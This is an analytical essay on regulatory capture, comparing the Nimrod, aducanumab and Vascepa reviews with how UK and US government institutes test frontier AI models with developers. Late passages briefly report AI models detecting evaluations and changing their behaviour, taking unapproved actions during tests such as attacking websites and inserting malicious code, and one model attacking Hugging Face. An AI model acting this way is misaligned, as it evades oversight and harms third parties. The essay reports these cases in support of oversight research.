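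*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) also recommended putting an independent authority in charge of military airworthiness. That December, the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including this one.

### The FDA and Biogen analyse two stopped trials

Biogen began two large trials of aducanumab (trade name Aduhelm) in 2015. It stopped both on 21 March 2019, after an independent committee monitoring the data found they were unlikely to meet their main goal. Most of what is known about the next two years comes from *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees. The committees' staff reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents.

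Two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the data with Billy Dunn, director of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which took place on 14 June 2019. The minutes describe the data set as "large but incomplete, complicated, and partially discordant". One of the trials, Study 302, now looked as if it might have succeeded, but the other trial's results did not match. The FDA proposed that a joint working group analyse the data further.

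This kind of analysis needs a sceptical reviewer because the analysts choose their methods after seeing the results. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each way of analysing its trial has a 5% chance of making it look effective. If the analysts try ten independent ways, the chance that at least one makes the drug look effective is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Nobody has shown that the FDA and Biogen searched for a favourable result, but a regulator normally guards against such false positives by judging analyses it did not help choose.

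In September 2019 the FDA's statistical reviewer told an internal meeting that the evidence did not meet the legal standard of "substantial evidence of effectiveness". At the end of that month Dunn concluded that the FDA had the information it needed to agree on a way forward. The FDA's statisticians had belonged to the working group, but from about October, after they had raised concerns, the group stopped inviting them and didn't consult them on the final details of its statistical models.

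The committees' staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. The items they list (45 working group meetings with both sides' leaders, 7 without them, and 66 other calls and exchanges) add up to 118. The exact number is unknown because the FDA kept no clear record. An FDA reviewer said Biogen took the working group's minutes and emailed them to the agency.

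The 115 contacts average about two a week, which is not surprising for a difficult application, and FDA guidance encourages frequent communication. The change in the group's membership matters more. The statisticians still objected after taking part in the joint work, so it does not seem to have softened them. After they left, those who carried on mostly had a more favorable view of the drug, and a group can become lenient through such departures even if nobody in it changes their mind.

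### The shared briefing document

Biogen completed its application in July 2020, and the FDA arranged for outside experts to discuss it on 6 November. The company and the agency normally write separate briefing documents before such a meeting, but for aducanumab they wrote one together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and its cancer office first made sure that its reviewers agreed. The Office of Neuroscience went ahead with a joint document even though the reviewers of aducanumab did not agree.

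Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments before it had finished its own sections. On 9 October, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the FDA had written for its own response into Biogen's section. In the final version, the advisers therefore read the FDA's words as Biogen's case, followed by the FDA's supposedly independent reaction to it.

The statisticians learned of the joint document when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due and at least a month after others had started writing. The neurology reviewers made several changes in response, but the FDA's internal review later found that the document did not give the two views equal weight and seemed to favour approval. In October Dunn's office decided it could not resolve the disagreement without postponing the meeting. Dunn remembered discussing the dispute with the head of the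 statistics division shortly before the document was due, but the division head did not remember the discussion.

None of the 11 advisers who read the slanted document voted to recommend approval. They did not think it reasonable to treat one successful trial as the main evidence when the other trial had conflicting results.

### Approval by a different route

The FDA had been considering ordinary approval of aducanumab for nine months when, on 7 April 2021, an internal council of experts also gave unfavourable feedback on it. Officials then turned to accelerated approval, which allows the FDA to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate for aducanumab was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain.

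On 26 April senior officials met to discuss the new route. Five of them supported approval, including the heads of the FDA's cancer and biologics centres. The director of the Office of Biostatistics dissented, saying the evidence was insufficient for accelerated or any other approval. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June.

The agency had not asked its outside advisers or the internal council about accelerated approval. At the November meeting, Dunn had told the advisers that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness. In its 2018 guidance, the agency had written that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that amyloid measurements predicted a benefit. Three of the advisers resigned, and one called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

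The FDA also approved the drug for Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials had included only patients in the early stages. The agency had suggested this broad wording to Biogen in June 2020. Some Biogen staff worried that the company would lose credibility if it promoted the drug for patients it had not studied, but an internal document recorded "NO plan to push back". Biogen asked for narrower wording a month after approval, once doctors had objected.

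Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, eventually refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, as Fortune (2022) reports.

### The FDA's defence

FDA officials said the conversation in Philadelphia was not unusual, because agency and company staff routinely talk at scientific conferences. They defended the joint work as part of the agency's public health mission, because no existing drug slowed Alzheimer's disease. They also said the case for amyloid had improved since the November meeting. Trials of two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, had linked a reduction in plaque to a benefit for patients, and some of those results were not available when the advisers voted.

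An office within the FDA reviewed the agency's conduct in early 2021, after the campaign group Public Citizen had complained twice. It finished on 30 May, eight days before the approval. The reviewers found "no evidence" that the contacts before Biogen applied were "anything but appropriate in this situation", a passage that Biogen quoted in its own defence, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Congressional report*. But they also found that:

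- the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects";
- the FDA had not dealt with its internal scientific dispute early enough;
- a joint briefing document "was not an appropriate approach in this instance".

They recommended that the FDA use joint documents only when its staff agree about the data, and that it keep records of informal contacts. In August 2022 the agency was still implementing these recommendations.

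The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees object that the FDA agreed to collaborate before anyone had done the analysis that might justify collaboration. This criticism is weaker than it looks, since nobody can know what data show before analysing them. A fairer question is why the analysis had to be joint. FDA staff could have asked Biogen for the data, analysed them separately and compared results, though that would have taken more staff and probably more time.

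The argument about amyloid also has some merit. In September 2022, Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that lecanemab had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. Two months later, another plaque-targeting drug, Roche's gantenerumab, failed in two trials. Amyloid was therefore a better surrogate than critics allowed in 2021, but still not dependable. Neither result shows that the FDA had enough evidence when it made its decision.

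### Did the joint work bias the FDA?

The aducanumab case shows several signs of capture. The FDA had the data, time and expertise it needed, but it decided in the company's favour against the advice of its own statisticians and all its outside advisers. The timing also looks bad, because officials seriously considered the amyloid argument only after the ordinary route to approval had failed.

Other facts are evidence against capture. The results for the similar drugs were at least partly new evidence, and the law expressly allows approval on a surrogate endpoint. The FDA also had a motive unrelated to Biogen, since millions of patients had no treatment that slowed the disease. Officials eager to help those patients might have approved the drug even if they had never worked with the company.

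It is also unclear how much the joint analysis contributed to the FDA's support for the drug. Dunn may have favoured the drug before the working group started, in which case the joint work did not create his commitment to it. The heads of the cancer and biologics centres also supported approval, though they had no obvious stake in a neurology project. The FDA eventually dropped the argument it had spent a year building with Biogen, that the trials themselves showed a benefit, but still approved the drug. This suggests that it was more attached to the drug than to the plan it had worked on with Biogen.

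The damage from the shared document is easier to establish. It obscured who had written what and left the statisticians little time to respond. Those faults would have mattered even if every FDA official involved had been impartial.

### When the FDA abandoned a plan it had accepted

In 2013 another part of the FDA did the opposite. Amarin, a drug company, sold a purified fish oil called Vascepa for people with very high triglycerides, a fat in the blood. It wanted to sell the drug to the much larger group whose triglycerides were merely high. The FDA had accepted the design of Amarin's ANCHOR trial under a special protocol assessment, a written agreement that a trial's design is good enough to support approval. The trial measured whether Vascepa lowered triglycerides, not whether it prevented heart attacks. In 2011 Amarin announced that the trial had succeeded.

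On 16 October 2013 a panel of outside advisers declined to support wider use without a trial that measured patients' actual health, according to NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013). By the end of the month the FDA had revoked the agreement. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reports that the agency no longer accepted a change in triglycerides as proof of lower cardiovascular risk in these patients.

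Amarin appealed and argued its case in public. The responsible FDA division replied that the company's evidence supported testing whether Vascepa prevents cardiovascular events, according to BioSpace's *Amarin Corporation PLC Takes Another Fall*. The division would not reinstate the agreement. Amarin's shares fell 24% on the day of that news, according to BioCentury's *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014).

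Amarin had already paid for the trial and met the agreed target, so the FDA had good reason to feel bound by its promise, but it broke the promise anyway. Amarin had a fair grievance, because such agreements are worth little if the agency can cancel them after a successful trial. One case can't show how often the FDA breaks such agreements, but it does show that early agreement doesn't always bind a reviewer. It doesn't show whether the drug prevents heart attacks, which is what the FDA wanted Amarin to find out.

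### Who could object, and who heard them

| | Nimrod | Aducanumab | Amarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote what | BAE wrote two phases of the safety case and the ministry's team wrote the third | The FDA and Biogen analysed the data and wrote the briefing document together | Amarin ran the trial on a plan the FDA had accepted |
| Who could object | The ministry's team and QinetiQ, but hardly any crews or maintenance engineers | FDA statisticians, an internal council and outside advisers | The FDA, its outside advisers and, on appeal, Amarin |
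| Did they object? | QinetiQ and the ministry's team signed | Yes, at every stage | Yes, and the FDA withdrew its agreement |
| Was the objection public? | There was none to publish | The advisers' was; the statisticians' was only partly visible before approval | Yes, within days |

The right to object was of little use in the Nimrod case because QinetiQ, the adviser that held it, did not know what was in BAE's reports, and the crews who knew the aircraft were unaware of the safety case. The 737 MAX had a similar problem, but there Boeing had never sent the FAA some of the crucial documents, whereas QinetiQ could have read BAE's reports.

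The FDA heard the objections to approving aducanumab and overruled them. The outside advisers spoke at an open meeting, and the agency later published the biostatistics director's dissent online, in a memo dated the day of the approval. About a month after the meeting, Public Citizen made the first of its complaints, and its letters led to the internal review that criticised the joint document. If the advisers had met in private, the FDA might never have examined its own conduct.

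Even an open meeting covers only the questions the agency chooses to ask. The FDA's advisers on aducanumab never voted on accelerated approval, the route the agency eventually took. Amarin, the developer of Vascepa, made a similar complaint. It believed its panel would have supported the drug if the FDA had asked about the use described in its agreement with the company.

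## When does early agreement catch more than it costs?

Amarin finished its trial before the FDA decided that it measured the wrong thing. If the agency had objected when it reviewed the design, Amarin could have measured heart attacks from the start or spent its money on something else. Objections are most useful before the developer has built or bought anything, which is the main reason to bring reviewers in early.

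### The case for starting early

In its *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains that it talks to reactor designers early because that is when regulators can have "maximum beneficial influence".

A reviewer who joins late also faces more pressure to approve, as the FAA did with the 787's wings. If Boeing had asked to leave out the copper foil while the change was still a drawing, the FAA could have refused with little disruption.

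Outsiders often need the developer's knowledge to design a good test. In the pump example, the obvious way for Maria Lund to test how the pump handles a failed flow sensor is to unplug the sensor. But the company's engineers may know from returned pumps that sensors rarely go dead. More often they drift, reading slightly lower each week, and the pump compensates by delivering more of the drug. The pump could pass 300 runs with the sensor unplugged and still overdose a patient when the sensor drifts. Lund might learn this by discussing the plan with the engineers, whereas the finished file would show her only 300 passes. Reiss (2012), in the Wake Forest Law Review, adds that industry can help regulators limit the unintended harm that regulators' own actions cause.

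The 737 MAX is weaker evidence against early agreement than it seems, because the FAA was too little involved in planning MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted delegation as long as the FAA was adequately engaged. Members of the panel recommended involving the FAA early so that it would know every design assumption and every later change.

The federal special committee went further in defending the existing system, warning that radical changes could undermine the "collaboration and expertise" behind it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee investigating the MAX, replied that 346 people had died "because the system failed". He was right that the system failed, but that failure is not an argument against early joint planning.

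### A third party in the room

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) uses an example from the political scientist John Scholz to explain both the appeal and the danger of cooperation. A firm that emits sulphur can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the agency can enforce the rules flexibly or to the letter. The example uses invented figures for how much sulphur the agency keeps out of the air each year and what the firm pays.

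| | Agency enforces flexibly | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict. If both do so, they end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, which is worse for each than the 100 tons at $2 million they could get by cooperating. The agency is tempted to accept the firm's voluntary effort and then also demand everything in the rulebook. Amarin could accuse the FDA of something similar.

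A regulator and a firm can cooperate more easily when they expect to meet again, because each can punish a breach next time. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back, and employed many people from that industry. These conditions also favour capture and corruption, since a firm that keeps meeting the same inspector can gradually learn whether she is open to a corrupt bargain. The FAA's Boeing office oversaw one company for years, which favoured both cooperation and capture.

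Regulators usually guard against capture by rotating inspectors or giving them little discretion, but this also makes cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite would rather keep the relationship between regulator and firm and add a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, which they call tripartism. The third party would have all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. In a factory, an elected union representative would accompany the safety inspector and could prosecute if the inspector wrongly declined to. When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most Australian states had recently reformed workplace safety along these lines.

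If a nurses' union had helped Lund and the company plan the mock ward test, it would probably have brought up night shifts. The union could also have challenged the approval in court, which the FDA's outside advisers on aducanumab had no power to do.

A firm can capture the third party too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose competition as a safeguard. If every member of the group can read the deals, rivals can expose a complacent representative and take the seat. They concede that tripartism will fail where the weaker party has no power and no information, and they suggest public money for technical advice. This lack of power and information is a serious limit for complex products. Their earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), describes an Australian federation of consumer groups that had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked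 for the drafts and minutes, so the committee's members knew the federation was watching.

They also call their case "purely theoretical" and ask others to find out where it holds. According to *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, so their proposals are unlikely to serve the general welfare. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, Braithwaite claims that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power", which is a more certain claim than a theoretical argument can support.

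### How Britain's nuclear regulator comments without writing the case

Generic Design Assessment is a voluntary review of a reactor design, which ONR and the environmental regulators usually carry out before anyone applies to build the reactor on a particular site. It takes about four years. In the first year, ONR and the company agree what the review will cover. In the second, ONR looks for problems that might rule the design out. It then spends two years examining samples of the detailed evidence. Four designs completed the process between 2012 and 2022, while the companies behind two others withdrew. The government has also asked the regulators to assess TerraPower's Natrium reactor, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR asked by government to start Terrapower reactor assessment*.

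ONR influences the plan by agreeing the scope, but the company writes the safety case. ONR raises a formal observation when it sees a possible shortfall, and an issue when the shortfall is serious enough to block approval. The company then proposes its own solution. ONR won't start an assessment if the design is so immature that ONR risks becoming part of the company's design process. ONR chooses which evidence to sample and can commission its own analysis at the company's expense, but this never replaces the analysis the company must provide.

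The process also covers changes made after the plan is agreed, which were the problem with MCAS. The company freezes the design on an agreed date, and the safety case must match that version exactly. Afterwards, a company committee grades each proposed change by its effect on safety and alerts ONR to the more significant ones. This is a good safeguard, but a company that misjudged a change as badly as Boeing did could still grade it as minor.

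ONR keeps its freedom to refuse because its approval of a design is not legally binding, and the eventual operator still needs a site licence and permission to build. Companies can get advice before the formal assessment through up to ten workshops and a review of up to six technical submissions. ONR, EA and NRW's *Early regulatory engagement for new nuclear projects* states that this advice does not indicate that a later application will succeed. The regulators write the record of each meeting themselves and publish a list of the organisations they have advised.

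One weakness is that ONR does not normally reassess at the building site what it has already accepted, unless the design changes or new information affects its judgement. This saves work, but a fault that everyone missed may not be checked for again. The guidance also describes only how the process should work, and the FAA's written procedures looked sound too. The completed assessments can't show how strict ONR is, because a company that expects a refusal can withdraw before ONR decides.

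### A model of faults caught and missed

Reiss argues that people should stop accusing each other of capture and study empirically when close relationships serve the public. A small invented model shows what such studies would need to measure.

Suppose a share f of a product's serious faults is visible when the reviewer and developer make the plan. The rest appear only later. An arm's-length reviewer, who sees nothing until the product is finished, catches 50% of the early faults and 60% of the late ones. Co-design raises the detection of early faults by g, because the reviewer learns more from the developer. It lowers the detection of late faults by l, because the reviewer is attached to the plan or looks only where it points. (The experiments on authorship leave the size of l very uncertain.) The share of all faults caught is then:

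- at arm's length, 0.5f + 0.6(1 − f);
- with co-design, (0.5 + g)f + (0.6 − l)(1 − f).

The difference between the two is fg − (1 − f)l, because the starting rates of 50% and 60% cancel out. Co-design therefore catches more faults when f is greater than l/(g + l). If g and l are both 0.2, co-design helps when more than half the faults are visible early.

| Share of faults caught | f = 0.6 | f = 0.3 |
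|---|---|---|
| Arm's length | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Co-design | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The size of l matters as much as f. If co-design lowered detection of late faults by only 0.05, it would help whenever f was above 0.2, and it would help in the right-hand column too.

The model also understates the benefit of early agreement, because it counts a fault as caught whether or not anyone fixes it. Suppose developers fix everything a reviewer finds at the planning stage but only 70% of what she finds in a finished product, when deadlines and cost discourage changes. With f = 0.3 and g and l back at 0.2, developers then fix about 41% of all faults under co-design and about 40% under arm's-length review, so the lower repair rate cancels out the late reviewer's advantage in spotting faults.

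A second reviewer can catch many of the faults that co-design misses. With f = 0.3, co-design catches 49% of faults. If a second reviewer finds 40% of the rest, the total rises to about 69%, compared with 57% for a single arm's-length reviewer. Adding the same person to arm's-length review would raise its total to about 74%, so a second review narrows the gap between the two methods from 8 percentage points to about 5.

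That gain depends on the second reviewer being able to see faults that the first could not. Of the 51% of faults that the first reviewer missed, 9 percentage points are early faults and 42 are late ones. If the second reviewer works from the same plan and misses all the late faults for the same reason, she finds only 40% of the remaining early ones, and the total caught rises to 53%. The two reviewers together then catch less than one reviewer would have caught at arm's length. EASA's first review of the MAX shared a blind spot with the FAA's in this way.

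### Which case does frontier AI resemble?

A reactor's designers choose most of what it does, but developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) discover much of what a model can do by training and testing it. Some abilities can appear late in training, and others only when users connect the model to new tools. If a model unexpectedly becomes good at breaking into computers, no reviewer could have seen that in a plan written before training. So for dangerous abilities, frontier AI probably resembles the case with f = 0.3.

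A reviewer can examine the safeguards around a model on paper, including who has access to the model's files, what the monitoring software records and who has the authority to stop a release. More than half of the serious faults in these safeguards may well be visible early. An outside reviewer could therefore reasonably agree on the safeguards with the developer in advance, while treating any early list of dangerous abilities as provisional.

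The value of f also depends on when planning stops. If the two sides reopen the plan after each stage of training, they can see any ability that appeared in that stage before they plan the next. A reactor company can freeze its design for years. An AI developer can also freeze one version of a model, but a review of that version is much less useful once the developer replaces it with a stronger one.

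All of this is guesswork until somebody measures the three quantities. To estimate f roughly, researchers could collect serious faults that were found late, give the original plans to specialists who don't know what went wrong, and measure the share they spot. ONR publishes its formal observations and issues, so someone could also count how many it raised at each step, although this would show when ONR found a fault, not when it could have.

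Ordinary records would be a poor guide to g and l, because reviewers may get involved earliest in the riskiest projects. A testing institute could instead choose at random which reviews it helps to plan. With the developer's cooperation, it could plant some faults in the plans and introduce others after both sides had agreed. The difference in detection rates between the reviews it helped to plan and the rest would give g for the early faults and l for the late ones.

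Real faults are harder to count because some escape everyone, but two reviewers working separately can estimate the total from the overlap between their lists. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so if she finds about half of all faults, the total is about 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. The true number will be higher if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of faults, because those faults rarely appear on either list.

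## How do government institutes and AI developers design evaluations together?

A testing institute would need a developer's help to plant faults in that developer's plans, and it needs similar help for its ordinary work. The two institutes with the longest record of testing frontier AI models are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department unit until recently called CAISI. Both test new models before public release, but only if the developer agrees to share them.

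Neither institute approves products. Maria Lund can refuse to approve the pump, but an AI company can release a model regardless of what the testers find. A captured testing institute could still help the industry by testing less rigorously or by keeping quiet about what it found.

### What the two sides share

On 5 May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before and after release and do research with the companies. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

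Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. It needs a threat description that covers who the attacker is, what tools he has and what counts as a break-in. It also needs a test suite, such as 40 tasks on simulated hospital networks. The testers then need to draw out the model's full ability, because poor instructions or the wrong tools can make it fail tasks it could otherwise do. The developer can help with all three, and usually knows the most about the last.

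The developer's advice can greatly change the result. If the model has a 10% chance of completing each task in one attempt, it should complete about 4 of the 40 tasks. If the testers allow ten independent attempts per task, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and the model should complete about 26. A real attacker can keep trying, so a plan that allows one attempt would make the model look much safer than it is. Like the 300 bench runs for the pump, this choice involves no cheating and would be easy to overlook in the final report.

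Removing the safeguards matters for a similar reason. Suppose the model can complete half the tasks but refuses 98 out of 100 requests. Testers would see a success rate of about 1% with the safeguards on, which is useful for judging the product customers will get. They would see 50% without them, which is closer to what a thief could do with a stolen copy. If a company keeps the model on its own computers, only the company can supply the version without safeguards.

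The testers also have to trust that the model they receive is the one the company will release. If the company trains it further after the tests, the testers will have assessed a version that was later changed, like the FAA engineer who assessed the weaker MCAS. Even the release version may behave differently under test, because recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). A developer who has watched a model for months may be able to warn the testers about this.

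Institutes also help developers. An institute can show a developer draft results or give it a safety case template, which influences what the developer thinks it has to prove. NIST expects the US agreements to lead to voluntary product improvements. If CAISI suggests a fix and later tests the fixed model, it is partly judging its own advice, which is a self-review threat. Refusing to suggest fixes would avoid this threat but leave users worse off.

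The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. This role is in tension with judging companies, because an office that depends on their willingness to work with it may find it harder to embarrass them.

### Who controls a joint test?

The US and UK institutes tested together as early as November 2024, when they and Singapore's institute led a pilot for an international network of such institutes. The report on the pilot names only the three leaders, so readers can't tell what the other members did. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) worked out each institute's part in the pilot and in two larger exercises in 2025.

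Government institutes and AI developers distinguish authority over the design of a test from authority over the resources needed to run it, such as computers, funding and access to the model. An evaluator can have either without the other. Within design, they also separate writing the tasks from setting the rules for scoring and analysis.

The July 2025 exercise shows why the distinctions matter. It tested AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore and the UK led it and did most of the testing and analysis. The United States did not take part. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own instruments. The resulting report lists Kenyan staff as co-authors. France, South Korea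 and the EU's AI Office ran some tests themselves, and Australia ran independent ones.

The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice bad scoring in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of work caused the errors, or that Kenya would have preferred a different one.

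Kenya helped design the exercise but had little control over how the results were measured. By contrast, an institute testing a company's unreleased model may control the tasks and scoring, while the company controls the model. In a separate set of 12 African projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on others to run them never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It still describes UK AISI's position fairly well. The institute has plenty of money, but it can't repeat a test on an unreleased model if the developer withdraws it.

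These exercises were between governments, and Singapore had no product to sell, so they are only a limited guide to work with a company. An account of a test with a developer would also need to cover how much time the testers had and whether the developer read the draft, because a company with a release date has an interest in both.

### Small budgets and no power to block a release

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
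|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan |
| How it gets unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The British figure comes from *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report by Reporter.gr. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the American appropriation has not changed for three years. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which is also the source for the loan, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

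Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISSI could use more money. He said the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. An institute that is short of money can become more dependent on developers, because testers with little time have more reason to accept the developer's advice on what to test.

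Neither institute can make a company act on its findings. Rost, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, describes accountability as an overseer's ability to see what the overseen party does, demand an explanation, and impose consequences. He rates the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on this measure, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw its authorisation. The testing institutes can see some of what companies do, as long as the companies cooperate, and can try to get explanations by publishing their findings, but they can't impose consequences directly.

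Government institutes' lack of power may also protect them a little, since a company has less to gain from influencing an institute that can't stop a release. The FDA had full power to refuse aducanumab and still approved it against the advice of its statisticians. But an institute without power has to rely on developers' goodwill to get models. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk.

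The US government stopped or delayed some releases in 2026, but its testers played little part in those decisions. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI, the government's testing centre, seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence. Other officials made the decision, including some who worked mainly on finance or politics.

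Confidentiality is another source of dependence. The May agreements allow testing in classified settings. Secrecy may be necessary when a result could help someone build a weapon, but outsiders then can't tell whether the testers were lenient. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

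New York state keeps more distance from developers. In November 2026 its governor launched a testing programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists, who can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Developers therefore have little access to withdraw if they dislike a report, but the programme can't examine models before release, as UK AISI and CAISI can because they have accepted some dependence on developers.

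### Has UK AISI gone easy on developers?

In August 2026, UK AISI announced that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions during evaluations. According to Reporter.gr, these included attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code.

The institute's announcement that OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked websites is good evidence that access has not silenced it. An evaluator anxious to please the two companies would be unlikely to publish this. However, OpenAI had already disclosed in July that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Announcing similar behaviour a month later was probably less damaging than it would have been in June, so it required less courage from the institute.

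Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and the tests it went through. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISSI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at the work. That is plausible given its larger staff, but companies write these cards, and CAISSI may have found things that nobody could publish.

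A company also has good reason to welcome some bad news. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards a month before release, the company can fix the weakness and describe the fix in the system card. A finding that the model is too dangerous to release would harm the company far more. UK AISI has a record of reporting vulnerabilities and alarming behaviour. It is harder to know what it would do with a finding that threatened a whole product, because it has no power to stop a product and so never has to decide whether to do so.

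On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access beforehand, which was the most worrying sign for the institute's independence. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The release came soon after the August findings, but it need not have been punishment for them. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and an unnamed US official later described to Politico a policy that would explain the company's decision.

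Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee about the missing model in a letter that quickly became public. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that he also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that he credited "the trusted relationships AISI holds" for its access to models. An institute can gain this kind of trust by being competent and discreet, or by not causing trouble. The institute's published findings are the main evidence that it has not been gaining trust by avoiding trouble.

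### Why did the US centre stop publishing?

CAISSI's difficulties in 2026 came mostly from politicians. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement of the May agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week of the agreements. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials had told the centre to remove it while they finished an executive order on AI security. President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The centre continued to test models internally.

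Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary why the centre had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. According to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), his complaint concerned omissions from the centre's latest work, so it may not have stopped publishing entirely.

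White House control then became more direct. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to two former government officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The sources were anonymous, but their account fits the October report.

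Political control and industry capture can produce the same silence, so it helps to ask what each would predict.

| | If developers had captured the centre | If politicians controlled it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the reports to stop? | Developers | Officials | White House officials; OpenAI wanted a stronger centre |
| Whose bad results went missing? | Mainly those of companies close to the centre | Anyone's | Information on Chinese models went missing too |
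| What happened to releases? | They became easier | They could become easier or harder | The administration blocked or delayed some American models |

The missing information on Chinese models is the strongest evidence against capture by American developers, who compete with those models and would have little reason to want unfavourable reports about them suppressed. The White House also removed a director who had come from Anthropic after four days in the job, partly because of its feud with the company, according to some officials. That removal would be unlikely if Anthropic had captured the agency.

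OpenAI discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISSI's power and publicly called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may think the centre does good work. But a company might also prefer to deal with familiar testers who cannot block a release rather than security officials who could delay it, and AI analysts thought the new order might cause such delays. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, OpenAI's support is compatible with capture but is not evidence of it.

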